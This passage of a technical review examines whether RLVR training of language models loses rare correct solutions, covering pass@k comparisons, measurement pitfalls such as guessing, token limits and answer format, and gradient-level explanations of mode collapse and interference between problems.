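- **More rollouts.** Raising the number per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly at large $k$, though the base model still overtook. They stopped this run after 220 steps, so some of the benefit may come from shorter training.
- **A KL penalty.** A coefficient of 0.001 left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much lower. In theory the penalty should help, but Kirk and colleagues had a similar surprise with the variety of summaries.
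- **A higher sampling temperature.** They raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the trained model stayed behind at large $k$.

The temperature result suggests that overconfident token choices don't fully explain the lost solutions. Raising the temperature flattens every next-token distribution, which adds variety everywhere, including where it only causes mistakes.

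### Gains and losses, question by question

A model's average score can stay the same after training even if it solves some new questions and fails some it used to solve. The October 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash*, by Wu and colleagues, therefore compares the base and trained models on each question and sorts them into four groups. A question is kept if both models solve it at least once, gained if only the trained model does, lost if only the base model does, and never solved if neither does.

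They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and up to 2,048 on most other tasks, which included science, programming, logic and factual questions. They mainly studied ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia researchers trained with an unusually long RLVR run.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Share of base model's solved questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
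| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 6.4% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.9% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but kept at least 93% of those its base model could solve. OLMo-2-1B, a small model from another family, had more turnover, gaining 83 questions and losing 104 at 256 attempts per question. A vision model gained 3 and lost 4.

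Questions near the limit of detection move in and out of the solved set by chance, so even a model compared with itself would show some gains and losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as ProRL-v2's 48 gains to 175 losses would almost never happen, while one as uneven as Phi-4's 16 to 23 would happen about a third of the time. Chance could therefore explain the loss in Phi-4 but not the loss in the small models.

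Wu and colleagues also tested whether training had made good reasoning less probable on the lost questions, as well as reducing the number of right answers. They took reasoning written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and calculated its perplexity under ProRL and its base model. On the AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of Sonnet's reasoning rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under ProRL. On the OlympiadBench questions it had gained, the perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. So the training changed how probable good reasoning was on these questions, not only how the model formatted its final answers.

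Results on generated puzzles show that the same training can affect tasks differently. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved within $k$ attempts.

| Task and model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring, base | 12 | 58 | 88 | 98 |
| Hard graph colouring, ProRL | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Family relationships, base | 14 | 68 | 90 | 100 |
| Family relationships, ProRL | 84 | 86 | 86 | 88 |
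| Leg counting, base | 4 | 16 | 30 | 40 |
| Leg counting, ProRL | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. ProRL made this far more reliable without reducing coverage, and by 2,048 attempts both models solved every puzzle. On leg counting, ProRL solved 30% of the puzzles within two attempts and no others in the next thousand, while the base model kept solving more. The gaps are small in absolute terms. Leg-counting scores mostly change in steps of 2 points, which implies about 50 puzzles, so the final 10-point gap is about five puzzles. The base model's first-attempt scores may also be low partly because it was unfamiliar with the required answer format, which ProRL had been trained to use. Wu and colleagues adjusted the prompts and the checker to reduce this problem.

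On the mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while its answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. DAPO-32B showed the same combination. In the AceReason and Skywork models, both kinds of entropy fell. Answer entropy fell and accuracy rose in every comparison.

### Replications and null results in 2026

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asks whether the published crossings are larger than sampling noise. Yang calculates a confidence band for the entire difference between the two models' pass@k curves, because neighbouring points on a curve reuse the same samples and separate error bars at each $k$ therefore can't settle the question. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some $k$ and entirely below zero at a larger one.

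Yang retested the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 mathematics problems with 128 samples each. All four base models overtook their trained versions, between $k=25$ and $k=74$. But only the 7-billion-parameter pair met the stricter criterion, and it did so narrowly and failed after a correction for testing several pairs. The other crossings may still be real, because with 1,000 problems the test often misses small losses. In a simulation based on one ProRL comparison, it detected a true loss only 21% of the time.

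A cleaner test used 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The limit matters because the checker marks unfinished answers wrong, and base models reach it more often than trained models. The table gives the trained model's lead in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossing supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
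| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The crossing still appears under a careful test in two small models, but not in two larger ones. For both small models, 33 of the 1,060 problems went from at least one success to none, while roughly a dozen went from none to at least one. The lost problems weren't simply the hardest. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times in 128 and the other not at all.

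In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that RLVR raised pass@1 by 2.1 points in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the drop is from 20 solved problems to 19. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, two tests of that model with 64 attempts each would give different results for the problem half the time. A one-problem difference therefore can't settle whether RLVR lowered pass@64. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems can't give a tight estimate, but still treats the result as decisive for that training set-up and cancelled a longer run because of it.

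*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) reports the broadest null result. It compares 20 released RLVR models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they started from, and each model answered each problem eight times. Out of 5,400 cases on physics problems, only the trained model succeeded in 392 and only the starting model in 457. On any test set, the problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 points to the trained model's score.

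Eight attempts are too few to say much about rare solutions. Shan Yang gave the base model 56 more attempts at 121 problems that it had failed eight times and that seemed solvable only after training, and it solved 87 of them. The study is good evidence that RLVR rarely adds or removes common solutions, but it leaves open what happens at several hundred attempts.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR brought limited gains at large $k$ and sometimes lowered pass@256. In contrast, *AuXSpec* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a 27-billion-parameter model at writing formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the supervised model it had started from. Of the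 problems that only one of the two models solved, the trained model solved 33 and the supervised model solved 1. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so rewarding checkable answers does not inevitably reduce coverage.

### Supervised training from the same starting model

By contrast, supervised training on written solutions tends to raise coverage. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model scored higher at every $k$. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning. But the distilled model had learned from a much stronger teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

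Wu and colleagues came closer by training the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problem set with each method. The table gives pass@256.

| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

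DAPO lowered coverage on four of the six benchmarks, while supervised training lowered it on none. The AIME results each rest on only 30 problems, but Minerva and OlympiadBench are large enough to take seriously. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher on the first attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), so anyone comparing the models on one attempt per question would have chosen the one with less coverage.

Chen Yang ran a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with many more attempts, up to 4,096 on each of 3,000 new problems. Four versions of GRPO, with different group sizes and KL strengths, fell behind the base model between $k=178$ and $k=234$. At 4,096 attempts they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems, while the supervised model led it by 24. The GRPO deficits are small enough that their confidence bands at 4,096 attempts include zero, although the run with groups of eight met the criterion for a crossing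 overall.

Supervised training also raised first-attempt accuracy in this experiment, by about 12 points compared with about 23 for GRPO with groups of eight, so training can improve first attempts without reducing coverage. Supervised training has an advantage, though, because the supplied solutions can show the model methods that it would rarely have found by itself. It can also make text less varied. In the Olmo 3 models, supervised training on teachers' reasoning removed most of the variety in meaning, so a model can write more uniformly and still solve more problems.

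### How the loss varies with scale, task and number of attempts

In the results from Wu and colleagues, the share of lost questions falls from almost 7% at 1.5 billion parameters to about 1% at 14 billion, which suggests that larger models lose less. But the 14-billion-parameter models got half as many attempts per question, which makes rare losses harder to detect. The base models at that size also solve nearly all the questions on several benchmarks, and may solve most of them often enough that there are few rare solutions to lose.

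Model size is clearly not the only factor. AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same distilled model, yet on OlympiadBench the first lost 6 questions and the second lost 31. The 9-point loss on Minerva occurred in a 32-billion-parameter model that started from a purely pretrained model. That is the largest size in these comparisons, but it is far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

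The choice of test matters at least as much. With 128 attempts, the same 32-billion-parameter model trailed by 9 points on Minerva but by only 2 on the problems Chen Yang used. ProRL-v1 lost 1 of the 498 MATH500 questions that its base model could solve, but 22 of 195 on Minerva. Its heaviest loss was on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where it lost 26 of 101 and gained 3. A model that names a different year each time will eventually hit the right one, so much of the SimpleQA loss could come from less varied guesses rather than lost knowledge.

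The number of attempts determines which model looks better. On the 1,060 competition problems, the two small trained models had a statistically clear lead over their base models for the first 10 or 11 attempts and were clearly behind from about 60. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who draws five answers per problem. With a hundred answers, the base model is better, but only by about 2 points.

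## How much of the measured loss comes from the way it is measured?

Measurement explains some but not all of the published losses, mainly those on mathematics tests with few problems and short answers. Some common test settings also miss losses that can be detected with better settings. Most of the dispute concerns pass@k at large $k$.

### Lucky guesses

Mathematics checkers usually test only the final answer, so a wrong argument that ends in the right number counts as a solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and uniform random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. If a base model's guesses are more varied than a trained model's, guessing alone could make the curves cross.

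To test this, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The metric uses the usual pass@k estimator, but $c$ counts only samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each piece of reasoning three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for reasoning that passed at least one, at least two or all three of these judgments, and checked difficult cases by hand.

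On ordinary pass@k, the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-32B, the model trained from it, and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Some of the base model's correct answers clearly don't deserve credit. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, it treated the rhombus as a square, put the centre in the wrong place and still got the correct answer, 480. In a problem about a tetrahedron, it wrote down a wrong formula, skipped the calculation and gave the correct answer, 104. It may have memorised that answer, since the problem is from AIME 2024, which is old enough to be in the pretraining data.

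Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone should reduce guessing. Suppose a share $p_c$ of a model's solutions have sound reasoning, which gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, while unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$. In large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad \text{unsound: }\frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

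where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.05$, these are +1.64 and −0.41. A lucky guess earns the same reward as a proof, but most guesses fail, so on average training discourages them.

The AIME results are still weaker evidence than they look. Each test has only 30 problems, and the judge's instructions require error-free reasoning, so a sound method with one arithmetic slip can fail. The trained model also produces flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand and found sound reasoning from the base model on most of the hardest questions they could judge.

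Programming is a better test because guessing rarely works. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. The trained model kept a clear lead on most versions at up to 1,024 attempts, as did Skywork-OR1-7B on the one version they tested it on. The mathematics version of Skywork, though, had no clear lead on AIME at large $k$, even on CoT-Pass@K.

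Other programming results are less favourable to RLVR. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on programming tasks too. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shapes model outputs, compares supervised and RLVR versions of OLMo 2 on HumanEval. At 13 billion parameters, the supervised version was half a point behind on the first attempt but almost 5 points ahead within eight attempts. At 7 billion, the RLVR version was slightly ahead within eight attempts. The loss therefore appears in some programming comparisons and not in others, and guessing by the models does not easily explain this difference.

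Chen Yang examined mathematics problems that models stopped solving after training. For nine problems that ProRL persistently failed, the base model produced complete, verified reasoning. On another problem, the base model used a valid counting argument to reach the correct answer, 179/250, which would be hard to guess, while the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

### How many attempts, and how long?

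Given enough attempts, even random text would solve every problem, so a comparison at large $k$ means little unless it states a realistic number of attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on generated probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved all of them within 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among those 30 values would have a 99% chance of solving any one problem within just 128 attempts.

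They propose Cover@$\tau$, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. If $G(\tau)$ is this share, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@$\tau$ over all thresholds. At $k=256$, 92% of the weight is on thresholds below 1%. On a harder version of the probability problems, the base model did well at thresholds below 1%, but its Cover@$\tau$ had dropped sharply by the 2.5% threshold. Across five kinds of generated problem, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at least 20% of the time, compared with 22.7% for a GRPO model.

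This shows that GRPO made the model more reliable, but a threshold of one fifth excludes every rare solution, so it can't show whether training lost any. To test that, it is better to draw the full number of samples being studied, because extrapolating from fewer is risky. When Chen Yang used 256 samples per problem to predict results at 4,096, the central estimates wrongly put one GRPO model ahead of the base model and the supervised model behind it. In 256 attempts, a model will usually have no successes whether its success rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. In 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% at the first rate and 4% at the second.

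The measured loss also depends on the length limit for each attempt, beyond which an answer counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. Leads are in percentage points.

| Token limit | Base answers that hit the limit | Trained answers that hit the limit | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) |
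| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) |

Only the 32,000-token test gave statistical support for a crossing. The shortest limit hid the loss and more than doubled the apparent gain on the first attempt. But a short limit can also produce a measured loss. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL hit the limit more often than their base model and scored below the base model at every $k$ up to 64. At 8,000 tokens, both scored above the base model on the first attempt, and neither had a statistically supported loss at larger $k$.

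### Learning the answer format

Training rewards a correct answer only if the checker can extract it, so a model can improve its score just by learning where to put the answer. To separate this effect from better reasoning, Du, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and graded its answers in two ways (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026). Strict grading required the correct answer to be inside the wrapper the model was trained to use (an answer tag or a box), while lenient grading accepted a correct answer without the wrapper.

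| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps of GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Base model with amplified features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error. The last row comes from an experiment in which Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to something recognisable. They fitted one autoencoder to the base model and all the training checkpoints so they could follow each feature through training. The features that GRPO strengthened most responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical delimiters and breaks between steps. Adding these features to the base model, without any training, reproduced most of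 GRPO's effect.

Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, strict and lenient accuracy both reached 40.8%, compared with 5.0% and 30.0% for the base model in that test. Judging from the percentages, the test probably had about 120 answers. If so, the lenient gain is about 13 answers, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. This is only suggestive evidence that the model's reasoning improved.

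Worked examples in the prompt can teach format too. They raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the trained model without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Format and familiarity with the task therefore account for nearly all of the gain from training on the easier problems, but about a third on the harder ones.

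Du and colleagues also looked at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong in a single attempt before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples, so these solutions weren't new. They weren't rare either, since the base model's average success rate on these problems was 23.5%. The experiment doesn't test whether the model lost any solutions during training.

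Learning the format can explain the trained model's lead on the first attempt, but not the base model's lead at large $k$. Suppose a base model finds the right answer in 2% of attempts and puts 9% of those answers in the required format. Rejecting the rest lowers its pass@256 from 99% to about 37%, so correcting for format makes the loss from training look larger. Formatting errors don't explain the trained models' failures either. On the problems they had lost in the 32,000-token test, Chen Yang found that over 99% of their answers finished normally in the required form, and that the checker hadn't marked any correct answer wrong.

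### Small tests and shared settings

On a 30-problem test such as AIME, each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points. If two models differ only by chance, either is equally likely to be the one that solves a problem the other misses. With four such problems, the same model would solve all of them 12.5% of the time, and with six, about 3% of the time. A loss on AIME therefore needs to be about 20 points, with no gains, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues tested lost four AIME problems and gained none, so chance remains a plausible explanation for its loss.

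Many studies also draw exactly as many samples as the largest $k$ they report. At that $k$, the estimator has only one subset to use, so each problem scores either 0 or 1. For a problem with a success rate of 0.5%, an estimate of pass@128 has a standard deviation of 0.50 with 128 samples and 0.22 with 512. Adding problems usually helps more than drawing more samples per problem, though. In Chen Yang's simulations of one comparison, about a million answers detected a true loss 88% of the time when spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time when spread over 1,000.

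Using the same sampling settings for both models could also disadvantage one of them. Yue and colleagues' temperature adjustment suggests that a shared temperature isn't the main cause, but top-p sampling could still make a rare solution impossible to draw. Yang retested 22 problems that ProRL had lost in a 16,000-token test, drawing 4,352 answers to each, 2,048 of them without top-p. ProRL still never solved 13 of the problems. It solved the other nine at least once, so the original test had counted them as lost when ProRL could still solve them, though rarely.

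Contamination is harder to rule out. If a test problem was in the pretraining data, a base model may recall the answer after enough attempts, and fine-tuning may make that recall less likely without affecting the model's reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's lead on CoT-Pass@K was largest on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training cutoff. Yang removed DeepScaleR's training problems from the 1,060-problem test, but the test draws on published competitions that may be in the pretraining data. Contamination is unlikely to explain the losses that Wu and colleagues found on generated puzzles, because a program can produce new ones.

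### Lost strategies on problems the model still solves

Pass@k can also understate the loss, because losing a strategy lowers the score only if the model has no other reliable way to solve the problem. Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of attempts and by geometry in 0.5%, and training changes these to 60% and 0.001%. Pass@256 stays close to 1, although the model has almost stopped using geometry.

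Each way of counting strategies directly has a drawback. Yu and colleagues group solutions by core idea, which is close to what people mean by a strategy but relies on judgements of similarity. Huang and colleagues' reinforcement test avoids those judgements but requires access to the model's parameters. Karouzos and colleagues compared programs' syntax trees, which is easy to automate, but the same algorithm can have several different trees.

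Counting distinct final answers doesn't show how many ways of reaching the correct one remain. In Chen Yang's controlled runs, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while supervised training reduced it to 8.6. These problems generally have one correct answer, so nearly all the answers that disappeared must have been wrong.

Even if solutions are sorted into strategies perfectly, the measured loss depends on whether a strategy's frequency is calculated per correct solution or per attempt. Suppose a strategy accounts for 5% of correct solutions when the model succeeds 20% of the time. If training raises the success rate to 80% and the strategy's share falls to 1.25%, the strategy still appears in 1% of attempts, as it did before training, though strategy entropy among correct solutions may fall. Measuring a loss of rare strategies therefore requires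 both frequencies.

### Which losses remain?

The AIME results can't establish a loss by themselves because of guessing and small samples. Correcting for answer format reduces the measured gain from training and tends to increase the measured loss. The best evidence for a real loss is Chen Yang's 1,060-problem test, which used a long token limit and enough problems to detect a loss of about 2 points in the two smaller models. Some of that loss may reflect guesses or memorised answers, because Yang verified the base model's reasoning on only some of the lost problems. The loss of strategies could also be larger, because the test can't detect lost strategies on problems that the trained models still solve.

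## Why do correct but rare solutions disappear during training?

Training can make a rare solution rarer in two ways. Training on a problem favours the correct solution the model already writes most often. Training on other problems changes the same parameters, which can also lower the rare solution's probability. Researchers call this side effect interference. Favouring the common solution doesn't lower a problem's pass@k, because the model still solves the problem. In published tests, the problems that models can no longer solve after training must therefore be lost mostly through interference, for which the evidence is less direct.

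### Equal rewards for every correct solution

With a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, the expected reward on a problem is $J$, the total probability of its correct solutions. It does not depend on how that probability is divided among them. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) attribute the loss of variety partly to this, because the final division then depends on the path that training takes.

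The simplest model in which to follow that path has one adjustable score $z_y$ for each complete solution, with probabilities $p(y)=e^{z_y}/\sum_{y'}e^{z_{y'}}$. Raising one score changes every probability:

$$\frac{\partial p(y')}{\partial z_y}=p(y')\left(\mathbf{1}[y'=y]-p(y)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y'=y]$ is 1 if the two solutions are the same and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the reward $R(y')$ and summing over all $y'$ gives the gradient of the expected reward:

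$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y}=p(y)R(y)-p(y)\sum_{y'}p(y')R(y')=p(y)\left(R(y)-J\right)$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ raises the score of each correct solution $y$ by $\eta(1-J)p(y)$, so a solution with probability 0.30 gets an increase 15 times as large as one with probability 0.02. The log of the ratio between two correct solutions' probabilities changes by $\eta(1-J)(p_1-p_2)$. The more common solution therefore becomes more likely relative to the rarer one with every step until $J$ reaches 1.

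*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it. When rewards are equal, though, the expected reward is the same however probability is divided among the solutions, and the concentration comes from the factor $p(y)$ in the gradient. If every correct solution's score rose by the same amount, the ratios between their probabilities would never change.

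A rare solution can lose share and still become more likely. Its log-probability changes by its own push minus the probability-weighted average of all the pushes:

$$\Delta\log p(y)=\eta\Big[p(y)(R(y)-J)-\sum_{y'}p(y')^2(R(y')-J)\Big]$$

The table gives these changes for $\eta=1$, with all the remaining probability on a single wrong answer.

| Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answer | Change in log-probability, common | Change in log-probability, rare |
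|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | +0.290 | +0.100 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.013 | −0.057 |

In the first row, the wrong answer loses enough probability for both correct solutions to gain. In the second, the wrong answer has little probability left to lose, so part of the common solution's gain comes from the rare one. The rare solution starts to lose probability once the model solves the problem a little more than half the time, so the loss comes from updates on nearly solved problems. GRPO makes those updates larger because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, this multiplies the changes in the first row by about 2.1 and those in the second by about 3.7.

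The rare solution can also start to decline earlier. If the 0.68 in the first row is split among 68 wrong answers with probability 0.01 each, the rare solution's change is −0.046 instead of +0.100. Each wrong answer is then so improbable that the gradient hardly lowers it. This may be the more realistic case, because models tend to make many different mistakes on hard problems.

However, exact gradients alone reduce the rare solution's probability only moderately. When training starts from the first row, with a single wrong answer, that probability rises from 0.02 to about 0.022, then falls to about 0.005 by the time the model succeeds 99% of the time.

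### What the KL penalty keeps

The KL-penalised optimum keeps the base model's proportions among correct solutions, so it would avoid even this loss. At 99% success, the two solutions would have probabilities of 0.928 and 0.062, which is still a ratio of 15 to 1.

This seems to conflict with the title of a 2025 paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, mostly because they define collapse differently. They want every high-reward output to have a high probability, so an optimum that keeps a ratio of 15 to 1 fails their standard. They show that when rewards are equal, changing $\beta$ can't help because it doesn't affect the ratio. When rewards differ and the penalty is weak, the optimum is narrow, as it is in training on human preferences.

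*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the same optimum prevents mode collapse, but it uses "collapse" to mean that some outputs have exactly zero probability. Both results are correct. Among equally rewarded solutions, the optimum never eliminates a rare one, but it doesn't make it more common relative to the others either.

In practice, training narrows the distribution further than the optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with these equal rewards ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the objective doesn't explain the collapse unless that ratio was already extreme. It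 can't explain any run that settled on 2, because the base model favoured 1. When GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards so that the optimum gave both numbers equal probability, many runs learned to produce both about equally often.

Part of the gap may come from how software implements the penalty. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens and adds the estimate directly to the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this produces a biased gradient even though the estimate is right on average. Differentiating the estimate captures how the parameters change the probability of the sampled answers, but not how they change which answers the model samples. Subtracting a simple log-ratio estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current model. A GRPO run with a KL penalty therefore does not optimise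 exactly for the solution that preserves ratios, which may be one reason the penalised run by Yue and colleagues lost coverage.

### How sampling turns a small lead into collapse

An exact gradient averages over every possible solution, but a GRPO update uses a small group of samples. Lochab and colleagues describe a cycle with four steps:

1. The model samples common solutions more often. In a group of $K$ rollouts, a solution with probability $p$ appears $Kp$ times on average.
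2. Each appearance of a correct solution adds the same push, so common solutions get a larger total push.
3. The difference in probability grows, which makes the next group more uneven.
4. Once a solution's probability is far below $1/K$, most groups miss it and it gets no push at all.

One experiment used a softmax model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and five random seeds for each starting point. When the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate every time. The entropy among correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum, and the effective number of solutions fell from 2.6 to 1.2. With a milder starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the same output dominated every time, and the effective number ended at about 1.4. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout.

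Even when the three outputs started with equal probabilities, training collapsed to just one of them. One output remained in three runs, and each of the others remained in one. Exact gradients would have left the probabilities equal, so sampling noise must have created the first small difference, which the updates then enlarged. This explanation is also consistent with the runs in which Qwen2.5-3B settled on the less likely number.

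Lochab and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the last step of the cycle irreversible. A solution with a probability of 0.001 still appears in about one of every 125 groups of eight samples, and training reinforces it when it does. But a training run may visit each problem only a few times, so the solution may never appear. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) defines a successful behaviour as available for further training only if the model can reach it within a fixed number of rollouts. It reports that RLVR can make behaviours needed for a later objective too rare to sample.

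An unsampled solution doesn't always lose probability. In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for when it does. Roughly, it loses probability when the correct answers in the sampled group were more probable than the wrong ones. This is typical of problems the model already solves well.

Suppose the common solution has probability 0.90, the rare one 0.02 and a single wrong answer 0.08, and a group of eight samples contains seven copies of the common solution and one wrong answer. With a strong penalty ($\beta=1$), the optimum for this group under Fan and colleagues' formula lowers the rare solution's probability from 0.020 to 0.015. The optimum for the full distribution would raise it to about 0.022. A single update moves only part of the way to the group's optimum. The formula is also approximate, because it treats the sampled advantages as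 fixed rewards. The log-probability objective Fan and colleagues write down has no maximum when some advantages are negative.

All these results assume that each solution has its own score, but a language model has no separate parameter for "solve it by geometry". Huang and colleagues found that reinforcing one solution mainly helps others that use the same method, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable for competition-style mathematics. Their finding doesn't show that collapse in a full-size model is as fast or as complete as in the toy experiment.

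### Losing a solution and losing a problem

In the softmax example, the probability of the rare solution fell to 0.5%, but the probability of solving the problem rose from 32% to 99%, so pass@k rose at every $k$.

In the simple model, without a KL penalty or clipping and with no parameters shared between solutions, GRPO can't lower the success rate on any problem, even with sampling noise and however many rare solutions it misses. When a group has mixed results, GRPO raises the scores of the sampled correct solutions, lowers those of the sampled wrong answers and leaves all other scores unchanged, so the odds of success on that problem can only go up. If every answer in the group is wrong, nothing changes.

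Real models share parameters between solutions and between problems. A correct solution may open with the same words as many wrong ones, so an update that makes the wrong ones less likely can make the correct one less likely too. Updates on one problem also affect others. This must account for nearly all the losses on benchmarks, because the model isn't supposed to train on the benchmark problems.

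### Interference between problems

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give a precise definition. If $p(x)$ is the chance of solving problem $x$, the interaction between two problems is the inner product of their gradients:

$$\kappa(x,x')=\nabla p(x)\cdot\nabla p(x')$$

A small step of size $\eta$ that raises $p(x)$ changes $p(x')$ by about $\eta\,\kappa(x,x')$. If $\kappa$ is negative, improving the model on one problem makes it worse at the other.

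Barakat and colleagues use this to explain why training directly for pass@k can lower pass@1. The inner product is symmetric, so the same expression describes the opposite case. A small gradient step on pass@1 changes pass@k by approximately

$$\eta\;\operatorname*{average}_{x}\left[\,k(1-p_x)^{k-1}\,a(x)\right]$$

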